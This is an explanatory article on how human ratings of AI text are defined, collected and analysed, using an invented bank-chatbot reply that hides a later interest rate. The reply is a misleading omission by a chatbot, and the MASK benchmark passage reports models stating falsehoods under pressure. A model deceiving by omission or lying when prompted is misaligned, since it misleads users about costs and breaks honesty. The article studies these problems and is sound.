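# Human ratings of text as data for AI systems: deceptiveness, clarity and acceptability

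## What is a measured judgment of a text?

A measured judgment of a text is a reader's opinion of one quality of that text, given on request and recorded in a fixed form so that it can be compared with other readers' opinions of the same text. A teacher's mark for the style of an essay is one example. Companies that build AI systems now pay for such judgments in large numbers, because chatbots such as ChatGPT produce prose, which has no answer key. Two replies to a customer's question can both be correct even though one is confusing. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that when users need to agree with a system's decisions, as in filtering abusive language or choosing what belongs in a summary, developers should train and test the system on data that represent those users' preferences.

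A *text property* is a named quality on which someone judges a text, such as deceptiveness, clarity or acceptability. A *rater* is a person who judges texts on request. Raters can be experts, users of the system, or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. A *rating* is one rater's judgment of one text, recorded as a score, a category or a choice between texts.

### Five ratings of a loan offer

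Most of what follows uses an invented example. A customer asks a bank's chatbot whether a certain loan is expensive. The chatbot replies, "You pay no interest for the first six months, and most applicants get a decision within a day." Both statements are true, but the reply leaves out that the bank charges 30 per cent a year from the seventh month. The bank shows the reply to five people, who rate it from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) on three properties.

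| Rater | Deceptiveness | Clarity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 2.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Rater C, who had once had a loan of this kind, immediately looked for the rate after the sixth month and gave the text a 6. The other raters saw little wrong with it, and a reader can't tell from the mean of 2.8 that anyone rated it so high.

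*Reliability* is how closely the ratings would match if the bank collected them again, from these five people or from others. *Validity* is how well the ratings measure the property named at the top of the column. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of such data and interviewed ten researchers who had collected some. They found that teams mostly judge quality by how well raters agree. Agreement is evidence of reliability but not of validity, since raters can share a mistake. If the bank had recruited five people like B, their deceptiveness ratings would have agreed almost perfectly, and the bank would have learned nothing about the missing interest rate.

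Validity depends on steps that come before any rater sees the text. Drawing on measurement theory in the social sciences, Harvey and colleagues list four stages: define the concept, turn the definition into an instrument such as a question with a scale, apply the instrument, and check the results. The bank skipped the definition, so its raters got only the word "deceptiveness" and each had to decide whether an omission counts.

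A stricter rule would not necessarily help. If the bank had told its raters to count the false statements in the reply, all five would have written zero, and the data would not have shown the omission. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a general tension between mechanical rules, which are easy to repeat but usually lose part of the concept, and broader human judgment, which captures more of it but leaves more to the individual reader. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary case from research on television violence, in which a UCLA team worked hard to get its raters to agree. As a result, the raters agreed with one another but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

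### Perception, intention and fact

The deceptiveness column records what five readers perceived, not what the author of the reply knew or intended, or whether the statements are true. A bank employee could have written the same reply in three different situations. In the first, the employee wrote it as a stock answer, knew the later rate and hoped that customers would not ask. In the second, the employee sincerely believed that the loan stays free of interest to the end. In the third, the bank cut the interest-free period to three months last week and nobody told the employee, so the reply is now false even though its author is honest. Raters who see only the reply cannot tell these situations apart, so the mean is 2.8 in all of them.

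Whether each version counts as deception depends on the definition. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional one as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The scheming employee meets this definition while saying only true things, if a customer draws the wrong conclusion. Philosophers call a true statement made to mislead a *palter*. They disagree about the sincere employees. Some hold that a person can deceive by mistake, while many call this misleading rather than deceiving.

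Researchers who study deceptive writing need a criterion they can apply to thousands of texts. They use a *veracity label*, which marks a text as truthful or deceptive based on what its author knew or did, regardless of what readers think. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, gathered 41 public collections with such labels, containing 387,995 statements in total. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, show how to produce the label. They had people argue in writing for a given statement, asked them what they believed, and marked a text as deceptive if its argument contradicted its writer's belief. On this criterion, "The Earth revolves around the Sun" is deceptive if its writer believes otherwise. The palter about the loan would probably pass as truthful, because its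 author believed both statements in it.

In American consumer law, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair trading, looks at the likely effect on the customer. As the FTC (2016) restated its test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The test as stated does not depend on what the author believed, so the sincere employee's reply could count as deceptive as easily as the schemer's.

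When the author is a chatbot, it is less obvious what "knew" should mean. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offer a working definition. They ask a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then raise the same fact in a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request for a press statement. They count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models of the time, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Newer models have replaced those, but the result still shows that accuracy can improve without honesty improving. The benchmark covers only explicit falsehoods and leaves out omissions, so it would not count the loan reply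 as a lie.

How much a rating can establish therefore differs from property to property. Clarity is largely a matter of readers' perception, so a text that its intended readers find clear is clear for most purposes, and no hidden fact about the author could show otherwise. But readers can think they have understood a text when they have not. For example, A, B, D and E might all misstate what the loan costs in its second year. Clarity ratings also apply to the text as the raters saw it, including its formatting. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had crowd workers rate the clarity of websites' terms of service. He had copied the pages from the web and had to choose between removing the formatting code, which risked losing bold type, font size and colour, and keeping it, which risked making the text harder to read. Either choice could change the ratings even though the wording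 stayed the same.

A reader's perception that a text is deceptive is only weak evidence that it is. Borgese and colleagues note that human judges who rely on intuition typically do only slightly better than chance at telling truthful statements from deceptive ones. Velutharambath and colleagues attribute the poor performance to a truth bias, a tendency to assume that what one reads is honest, and conclude that people are unreliable raters of deception. Readers who are deceived by a text also don't notice the deception, so they give it low scores for deceptiveness. In the loan example, the reply deceived everyone except the one person who rated it highly deceptive. To find out whether the reply misleads customers, a bank would do better to ask them what they think the loan costs.

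Whether ratings of acceptability can be wrong depends on what the bank wants to know. If it wants to know whether customers find the reply acceptable, their ratings settle the question, at least for customers like them. If it wants to know whether the reply meets a rule, such as its own policy on disclosing interest rates, the ratings are evidence about compliance and can be wrong.

Kraus and Kroll borrow a scale for placing these cases. One end covers content that anyone can observe, such as how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, where disagreement means that somebody miscounted. The middle covers patterns that good instructions can define but that still leave room for reasonable doubt. The far end covers judgments that draw on the rater's own background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist, where the spread of answers is part of the finding. Acceptability belongs near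 the far end, but deceptiveness fits the scale badly. If intention defines deceptiveness, it has a right answer, as a word count does, but the text doesn't contain that answer. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility, meaning that the item doesn't contain enough information to determine the rating, and retraining the raters will not supply it.

### Where the data come from

Asking people is slow and costs money, so developers also use data they can get without asking anyone. The table compares the three sources.

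| Source | What it consists of | For the loan reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asked-for ratings | Judgments of a text that raters give on request | Five people score its clarity from 1 to 7 |
| Scraped signals | Traces that people leave online for purposes of their own | Upvotes, after a customer posts the reply on a forum |
| Inferred scores | The output of a formula or of another model | A readability formula based on the length of words and sentences |

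Scraped signals and inferred scores are *proxies*, which are used in place of ratings of the named property. An upvote for the loan reply might mean that the reader found it clear, or wants the loan, or likes the person who posted it. The readability formula would give the reply a good score for its short words, even if the interest rate in it were wrong. Kraus and Kroll make a similar complaint about BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that score a machine's text by comparing it with a reference text. Both take little computation, but research has found that they correlate poorly with human judgments. A newer kind of inferred score comes from an *AI judge*, a language model (the kind of system that underlies a chatbot) instructed to rate texts in place of a person. Harvey and colleagues point out that if the purpose is to learn what people prefer, a machine's rating is the wrong kind of data, however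 good the model is.

### Testing and training

Developers can test a system against human ratings. For *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automatic scoring, people rated headlines, translations, summaries and other machine-written texts on four dimensions, including clarity. Google uses ratings of its own products similarly. In a statement to the *Guardian*, which Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the company said its raters' scores are one of many inputs that help it measure how well its systems work.

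Kraus and Kroll describe a technology company that had to choose between two classifiers, programs that decide which questions to keep away from a chatbot because the answers might be inappropriate in a business setting. Out of 7,795 questions, the stricter classifier blocked 988 that the other let through, and let through only 23 that the other blocked. Kraus and Kroll took 50 of the 988 and recruited 86 people who resembled the chatbot's future users, of whom 80 passed an attention check. Each person saw ten of the questions and said whether answering them called for a personal opinion or a value judgment, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Agreement among the raters was low, but most of the questions drew answers on the "yes" side, and Kraus and Kroll recommended the stricter classifier. The ratings support that choice only if we assume that a chatbot should refuse questions that call for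 opinions, which the raters were not asked about.

Developers also train systems on ratings. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, described an example from leaked documents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has hired hundreds of contractors to read real users' requests, summarise what each user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of possible replies. One of the guides describes an excellent response as helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Scores run from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Although the guide mentions accuracy, the contractors flag obvious mistakes and otherwise leave factual correctness ungraded, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, so they would have little reason to look up what the bank charges from the seventh month.

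Much training relies on a simpler kind of rating, the *preference*, in which a rater chooses the better of two or more texts, usually without naming a property. Developers use ratings of either kind to build a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a new text. They then use its scores to train the chatbot. Kraus and Kroll object that training on preferences in this way confines human judgment to a single dimension. A rater may choose the short loan reply over a longer one that states the later rate because the short one is clearer, but the record of the choice will not show that the chosen reply was less honest.

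Researchers were measuring people's judgments long before anyone used them to train AI systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to training on preferences, traces the idea that people have preferences back to Aristotle's *Topics*. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn many choices between pairs of items into positions on a scale, and in 1932 Rensis Likert introduced the graded questions that surveys still use and from which the bank's seven-point scale descends. Social scientists went on to develop their own methods in each field and, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) recounts, rarely settled the underlying theoretical disputes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats two of their warnings for AI developers, that the order of questions can change the answers and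 that people may form a preference only while stating it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and developers of chatbots later applied the approach to written replies. Knowledge still passes unevenly between the fields. For example, a data scientist whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had only recently discovered that political scientists had long compared texts in pairs.

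## How are large sets of ratings collected?

The bank can get five ratings of one reply from its own staff. Five ratings for each of 2,000 replies makes 10,000 ratings, and the bank will probably have to pay people outside the company for them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers took an average of 54 seconds to mark the themes in a passage of about 600 characters. At that speed, 10,000 ratings would take about 150 hours and cost roughly £1,350 at £9 an hour, before platform fees.

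Most collectors follow a similar order. They choose the texts, word the question, recruit and train raters, test whether the raters are paying attention, have several raters judge each text, remove bad data and document the result. Each step prevents some errors and can introduce others.

### Two collections

In OpenAI's Project Lily, for example, contractors pick their tasks from a dashboard, as Cox reported in September 2026 for the technology news site 404 Media. They see a user's request and sometimes the whole conversation, or a summary of what that user has asked the chatbot before. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of the 404 Media report, they summarise the request in one sentence, compare four replies and note at least three points on which these match or miss the behaviour that OpenAI expects. They score replies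 from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justify their choice in writing.

OpenAI wants these replies to be clear and warm. It also uses the contractors' work to make ChatGPT less *sycophantic* (less inclined to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear) and to stop it from presenting itself as a person. According to Tom's Hardware, the chatbot may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like". Contractors also check for patronising tones and too many emojis.

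*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset for studying how people differ in what they want from a chatbot. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves, and the researchers then asked each to hold six conversations. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered the participant's first message. The participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued talking to the model with the highest score. After the conversation, the participant rated that model's first reply on further sliders for fluency, factuality, safety, helpfulness, creativity, diversity and fit with the participant's values. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

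### Choosing the texts

If the bank's staff pick replies from memory, they will mostly pick the ones that caused complaints. A random sample from the chatbot's logs avoids this and shows what customers usually get. However, it may contain very few deceptive replies, so a bank that wants to measure deception might add more replies about fees. It then has to keep the two groups separate, because an average over both would not describe ordinary conversations.

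OpenAI uses real requests to avoid tuning ChatGPT to questions that nobody asks, but this reduces users' privacy. In some of the requests that Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share the content. OpenAI runs the conversations through a program that removes personal details before contractors see them, but acknowledges that the program can miss some details and remove too much elsewhere, especially in short texts. Removing too much also affects the ratings. If the program deleted a customer's income from a conversation about loans, a contractor could not judge whether the advice suited that customer.

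Researchers can use invented requests to avoid exposing real users. In a separate study, OpenAI showed about 1,000 people from 19 countries up to 20 requests each from a hypothetical user. Such requests may differ from what real users ask, and researchers could not detect the difference from the ratings alone.

For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues let participants write their own messages. They asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. This widened the range of topics, though the dataset probably contains more controversy than ordinary use does. The researchers also told the models to limit replies to 50 words, so that length would not affect the scores and participants would not tire. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about long replies, such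 as one that doesn't mention a loan's later interest rate until the fourth paragraph.

### Wording the question

The bank first gave its raters only the word "deceptiveness". It could instead ask, "How likely is a customer who reads only this reply to get a wrong idea of what the loan costs?", with 1 labelled "very unlikely" and 7 "very likely". Raters would then know whose understanding matters and that omissions count. The labels make raters who hold the same opinion less likely to record different numbers. But the question also prompts raters to look for hidden costs, which an ordinary customer might not do. The scores could then overstate how many customers would notice a problem.

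When a single score covers several qualities, it's unclear which of them the rater had in mind. A clear but flattering reply and a muddled but sober one could both get a 4 on Project Lily's scale. The written justification records the reason for the score, but this only helps if somebody reads it. Contractors also look more closely at medical, legal and financial replies that cite no sources, according to Punto Informatico. The loan reply would be one of these, so contractors might score it lower than the bank's customers would.

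PRISM has a separate slider for each quality and lets participants mark a quality as not applicable, such as factuality when the reply is a poem. The software records each slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, but Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers from participants to prevent *anchoring*, the tendency of a first number or suggestion to pull later judgments towards it. They acknowledge that sliders require more thought than picking the better of two replies and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's, which is one reason many collections use comparisons instead.

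In PRISM, participants used the seven sliders only on the reply they had liked best, and most of those scores are close to 100. The dataset therefore contains far less information about unclear or unsafe replies than its size suggests. A person who already likes a reply may also give it high marks for everything. One participant typed only "municipality", got a short definition and gave it 100 on all seven sliders, including creativity. The participant may have been delighted or may have wanted to finish, and the scores are consistent with both.

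A fixed list of qualities can also leave out the one that matters most to a rater. In its study with 1,000 people, OpenAI asked participants to rate six ready-made criteria for each request, from −10 to 10, and let them add their own, which it did not show to other participants. A participant could have added "states the rate after the offer ends", but only that participant would have rated it, so OpenAI could not have learned from the scores whether others agreed.

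### Recruiting and paying raters

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Outside Britain and the United States, most of its workers live in Europe and North America. A single open call would have filled up with people from a few countries, so they set up 33 separate national studies with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar share. For Britain and the United States, they recruited samples of at least 300 people each that matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender.

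Quotas can balance only the characteristics that the collector thought of. PRISM's participants all speak English, and they are still disproportionately white, Western and educated. In the survey, 89 per cent said they were somewhat or very familiar with language models. A bank could recruit raters who match its customers exactly in age and gender but know more about loans than the customers do. In the five-person example, C's past experience with such a loan affected the result more than any census characteristic did.

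PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so it paid participants about £16,000 in total. One Project Lily contractor in North America reported earning over $50 an hour, which is far from typical. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks.

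Employers often set an expected time for each task, which keeps costs predictable and discourages idling. More than half of the surveyed workers who had such a limit said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey comes from organisations that campaign for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so its percentages may not apply to the whole industry. But the complaint also appears elsewhere. In the *Guardian* article on Google's raters that casilli.fr reproduces, one worker began to doubt the quality of her own ratings as the limits tightened. In May 2023, a contract worker for Appen, another supplier of raters, warned the US Congress in a letter that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

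Hurried reading probably distorts some ratings more than others. A rater can notice a clumsy sentence in seconds, but noticing that the loan reply leaves out the later rate requires thinking about what a complete answer would contain. Time pressure would therefore tend to lower scores for deceptiveness, and averaging over many raters would not remove the error, because it shifts all their scores in the same direction.

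### Training raters

Without training, each rater has to invent a definition. In the union's survey, 87 per cent of workers said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for, and the report lists unclear evaluation metrics among their complaints. Better pay does not necessarily solve this. Tom's Hardware reports that the Project Lily contractor on over $50 an hour said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If the bank changed its guidelines in March, a rise in clarity scores between February and April might come from the new rules rather than better replies. The bank can check by having its raters rescore some of February's replies under the new rules.

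Training can also replace the judgment the collector wanted to measure. According to casilli.fr, one of Google's raters described choosing the reply that best fitted the company's guidelines and then scoring it for violations. Her choices show how well replies comply with Google's rules, which might differ from her own preferences. Kirk and colleagues wanted participants' own opinions, so they gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good. The bank would need trained raters to check whether replies follow its disclosure policy, and untrained raters to find out what customers think.

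Many teams start with a pilot, a small trial in which raters judge the same texts and discuss where they differ. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, did this before classifying research papers by how fully each described its raters, and revised their categories afterwards. At least two people then classified each paper independently, giving the same answer 79.2 per cent of the time. They discussed their differences, and a third person decided any cases that remained unresolved.

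This procedure suits questions that the text answers, but it is riskier for opinions. If the bank's five raters met to discuss the loan reply, the four who saw nothing wrong might persuade C to change the 6, or C might show them what they had missed. Either way, the bank should keep the first ratings, because only those show how people read the reply on their own.

### Checking the work and removing bad data

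To find raters who are guessing or have misunderstood the task, collectors include *test items*, which are texts whose correct rating they believe they know. A simpler *attention check* tests only whether the rater is reading, for example by telling them to choose a particular answer. Schroeder and colleagues took their test items from a pilot in which 15 people judged the same passages. They chose judgments on which 13 or 14 of the 15 had agreed, and gave each rater two of these among 20 ordinary passages. Raters failed 11.6 per cent of these tests.

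Test items of this kind measure agreement with the majority, which works when the majority is right. But if the bank used the loan reply as a test item and set "not deceptive" as the correct answer because four of five people had said so, it would mark C, the only rater to notice the omission, as careless. It would be safer for the bank to ask how long the interest-free period lasts, which anyone who has read the reply can answer.

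Giving each text to several raters protects against one person's mistake or unusual taste. Schroeder and colleagues used five raters per passage and accepted a theme if at least three had marked it. A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share, and, like the mean, it would hide C's rating. The number of raters a text needs depends on how reliable the ratings are. In PRISM, each reply was part of one participant's live conversation, so only that participant rated it. If one participant gave a reply 40 and another gave a similar reply 80, we can't tell from the dataset whether the people or the replies differed.

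Some raters deliberately give bad ratings. A contractor who has trained models for several AI companies told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that it mattered among hundreds of other raters. Suppose 80 per cent of honest raters prefer reply A to reply B. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, A's share drops to 77 per cent. If they instead choose the reply they think is worse, it drops to 74 per cent. A still wins easily in both cases, but a 52 to 48 split would become harder to call, and when a reply has only one rater, no other ratings can offset a bad one.

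Collectors usually look for careless raters among people who fail tests, finish implausibly fast or give every text the same score. Deleting their ratings makes the data cleaner, but it can also remove fast readers, or people who really did like everything. It also leaves some texts with too few ratings. Schroeder and colleagues dropped 16 of 200 passages from part of one analysis because only four people had rated them. The bank should set its rules for removal before it sees the scores, because its staff could otherwise convince themselves that the raters who disliked the chatbot were careless.

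### Documenting the result

Anyone who reuses a set of ratings depends on what the collectors wrote down. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The papers described 2,667 tasks in which people rated, labelled or wrote texts.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
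|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited people | 90.4% |
| People's expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Guidelines available to readers | 34.1% |
| People's language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

These papers usually report how much data they collected, but often don't report whether the raters understood the language or the task. This is a serious gap for clarity ratings, since a text that is clear to a fluent reader may confuse a learner. Papers that used ratings to evaluate a model reported less than papers that built a dataset, even though their main claim often depended on the ratings.

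In 2022 the conferences that publish most of these papers introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist immediately led to substantially better reporting. Reporting had been improving since 2018 and improved more slowly after 2022. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

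The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract these details from the papers. On 72 tasks that people had also classified, the model matched the final human answers 79.9 per cent of the time. It matched the answers that individuals gave before discussion 74.8 per cent of the time, while two people matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time. The percentages in the table are therefore approximate. They may also make reporting in the field look more thorough than it is, because the researchers searched for papers whose titles or summaries mention human raters, and such papers may describe their raters more carefully. Some authors will have trained their raters without mentioning it, so a missing detail doesn't prove that a step was skipped.

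Documenting raters more fully can compromise their privacy, because a detailed profile can identify a person even without a name. Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a pseudonymous profile and asked participants to leave personal details out of their written answers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on subjective topics to report raters' backgrounds, including their politics, but warn against collecting sensitive information that the task does not need.

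### Did a person make the rating?

Researchers who pay for human ratings can no longer be sure that humans produced them. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid a small group of crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of them had used a language model. This early estimate may not apply to ratings, because workers are more tempted to use a model for writing a summary than for choosing a number from 1 to 7.

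In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the journal *PNAS* that an AI program he had built to answer online surveys passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. This undermines a common safeguard, since attention checks were meant to separate careful people from careless ones and can't establish that the respondent is a person. The study did not measure how many respondents in real surveys are programs.

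Some professional raters use AI too. Cox spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand people. All three said that the rules forbid using AI for the work, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One said they see it "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is, because the contractors know only of the colleagues they noticed or who got caught.

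The companies respond with bans and human inspection. Under the rules in one document, contractors who review other people's work must not use AI detection tools, which the document describes as unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern of the work instead of a single clue, and they must not explain to a colleague why they suspect AI. This secrecy makes the ban harder to evade, but it also means that wrongly suspected workers have no specific evidence to rebut. Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors for this work, told Cox that it removes people from a project after confirming that they used AI.

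The bank could also check the ratings by having a small group of people rate some of the replies under supervision. If their scores clearly differ from the online raters' scores, the bank has reason to investigate, although the groups may also differ for innocent reasons such as age or experience. This check matters most if the bank plans to compare an AI judge with its human raters. If a similar model produced some of the "human" ratings, part of the AI judge's apparent agreement with people would be agreement with that model.

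### Ratings made after seeing a model's suggestion

Some collectors openly combine people and models by having a model propose an answer and a person approve or correct it. They expect to save time and still get a human judgment. Schroeder and colleagues tested this arrangement with 410 crowd workers, who marked which of 20 themes occurred in passages from New York group discussions about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. One group worked unaided. The others saw themes proposed by GPT-4 as a list, as a list that named AI as its source, or as answers already highlighted.

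The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's proposed themes the raters had also chosen.

| Raters out of five who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Raters who knew that the suggestions came from an AI system also followed them, enough to change what a reader would conclude about the discussions. Unaided raters found four passages in which people said they based their decisions on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

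The suggestions also raised GPT-4's score on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model proposes wrong themes or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers repeated the test with its suggestions. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons, so neither model had improved. Agreement among the raters also rose, so anyone collecting ratings who used agreement as a sign of quality would have judged the assisted ratings to be better.

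The raters also did not work faster with GPT-4's suggestions. They spent 66 to 79 seconds per passage with the suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions helped. Raters who saw the suggestions felt that they understood the task better, but they failed the test items about as often as raters who did not.

It is unclear how many of the changed answers were mistakes, because there was no independent record of the right answers. With 20 themes to keep in mind, a rater could easily overlook one, and a suggestion might have been a useful reminder. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do. They tested themes rather than qualities such as clarity, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. But if the aim is to evaluate the model, the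 objection holds even if the suggestions were good, because the raters' answers were no longer independent of the model's.

For the loan reply, a suggested deceptiveness score of 2 would match the scores A and D gave without it. C would have to decide whether to still give a 6 when the model suggests a 2 and the task seems easy. If the bank wants to help its raters with suggestions, it can ask for their own scores before showing them the model's, or it can have some replies rated without suggestions and test the model only on those.

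## Should raters score texts or compare them?

The bank's five raters scored one reply at a time. The bank could instead show them two replies side by side and ask which is more deceptive. Suppose reply A is the original, which mentions the six interest-free months but no later rate. Reply B adds "after that, our standard rate applies", but omits that this rate is 30 per cent a year. A rater who hesitates between a 4 and a 5 for reply A may see at once that it leaves out more than B.

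### Six response formats

| Format | What the rater does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Says whether the reply is deceptive | Raters draw the line in the same place |
| Graded scale | Picks one of 5 or 7 points | Raters use the points alike |
| Slider | Sets a marker between 0 and 100 | Raters can tell small differences apart |
| Magnitude estimation | Scores the reply relative to a reference, such as 20 for "twice as deceptive" as a reference worth 10 | Raters can judge ratios |
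| Paired comparison | Picks the more deceptive of two replies | One dimension is enough to order the replies |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the most and the least deceptive of a small set, usually four | As for pairs, and raters can keep the whole set in mind |

Raters see some properties as either present or absent, not as matters of degree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) studied whether a chatbot's reply was a reasonable continuation of a conversation. In a pilot, raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so the researchers settled on a yes/no question. The bank could also use a yes/no question for its disclosure rule, since a reply either states the later rate or doesn't.

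The steps on a graded scale may be unequal. As Han, Yu and colleagues point out in *Baby Bear* (2024), the distance from "slightly" to "moderately" negative may differ from the distance from "moderately" to "strongly" negative, yet averaging the scores treats the two as equal. A slider has no fixed steps, but its starting position can influence where raters stop. A visual analogue scale avoids this problem by giving raters a blank line to click on.

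In magnitude estimation, raters score every text relative to the same reference text, using numbers they choose themselves. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) calls the reference text the modulus. The organisers of a contest between text-writing programs combined magnitude estimation with ranking and showed crowd workers five outputs at a time. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that the ratings were significantly more consistent than with other methods.

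Chatbot developers usually ask raters which reply they prefer and by how much. Some early projects offered eight levels of preference, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An even number of levels has no middle, so raters can't declare a tie. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a study with 360 people, includes another way to combine comparing and scoring, in which raters rank several items and mark how far apart they are.

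### How the format distorts judgments

Raters use scales differently. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s among an expert's scores ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Comparisons avoid this problem because a generous rater is generous to both texts, but raters still differ in how often they declare ties. Some of the experts never declared one, while one expert did so in 25.7 per cent of the pairs.

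Order also affects raters' judgements. An ordinary reply can look good after a terrible one, and a hurried rater may favour whichever reply is on the left. *DARC* (2026), which used both scores and comparisons for chatbot answers, randomised the order in both formats. Randomising keeps the bias from favouring one system, but the bias still adds noise.

People can also prefer one text in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for answers by an early language model, and separately asked people to compare the same answers in pairs. The two formats led to the same result for only about 40 per cent of 500 pairs, but in most of the mismatches one format produced a tie and the other did not.

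| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| Equal scores, but one answer won the comparison | 27.5% |
| Unequal scores, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| The answer with the lower score won the comparison | 14.2% |

When scoring and comparing both produced a winner, they picked different ones in about a third of cases. Part of this is probably ordinary disagreement, since a single rater matched the majority of three others only 62.7 per cent of the time even when all four made comparisons. But raters also seem to attend to different things when scoring than when comparing. In one example, those who compared preferred the denser answer, while those who scored had marked it down for not following the instructions.

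The rating format can even change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues used feedback from GPT-3.5 to make two improved versions of a model, one from scores and one from comparisons. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-based version had gained 11.2 percentage points against a rival model, and the score-based version 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the comparison-based version had gained about 4 points and the score-based version about 5.

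### The Bradley-Terry model

To place many texts on one scale, researchers have to turn choices into scores. They commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which each text has a score *s* and the chance that raters choose A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is one half. Suppose the bank asks which reply is more deceptive, and raters choose A in 75 of 100 comparisons. The difference between the scores follows in three steps:

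- 0.75 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))
- exp(−(sA − sB)) = 1/0.75 − 1 = 1/3
- sA − sB = ln 3, or about 1.10

The quick way to get this number is to take the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, here 75/25. With only 100 comparisons, the estimate is rough. If the choices are independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.55.

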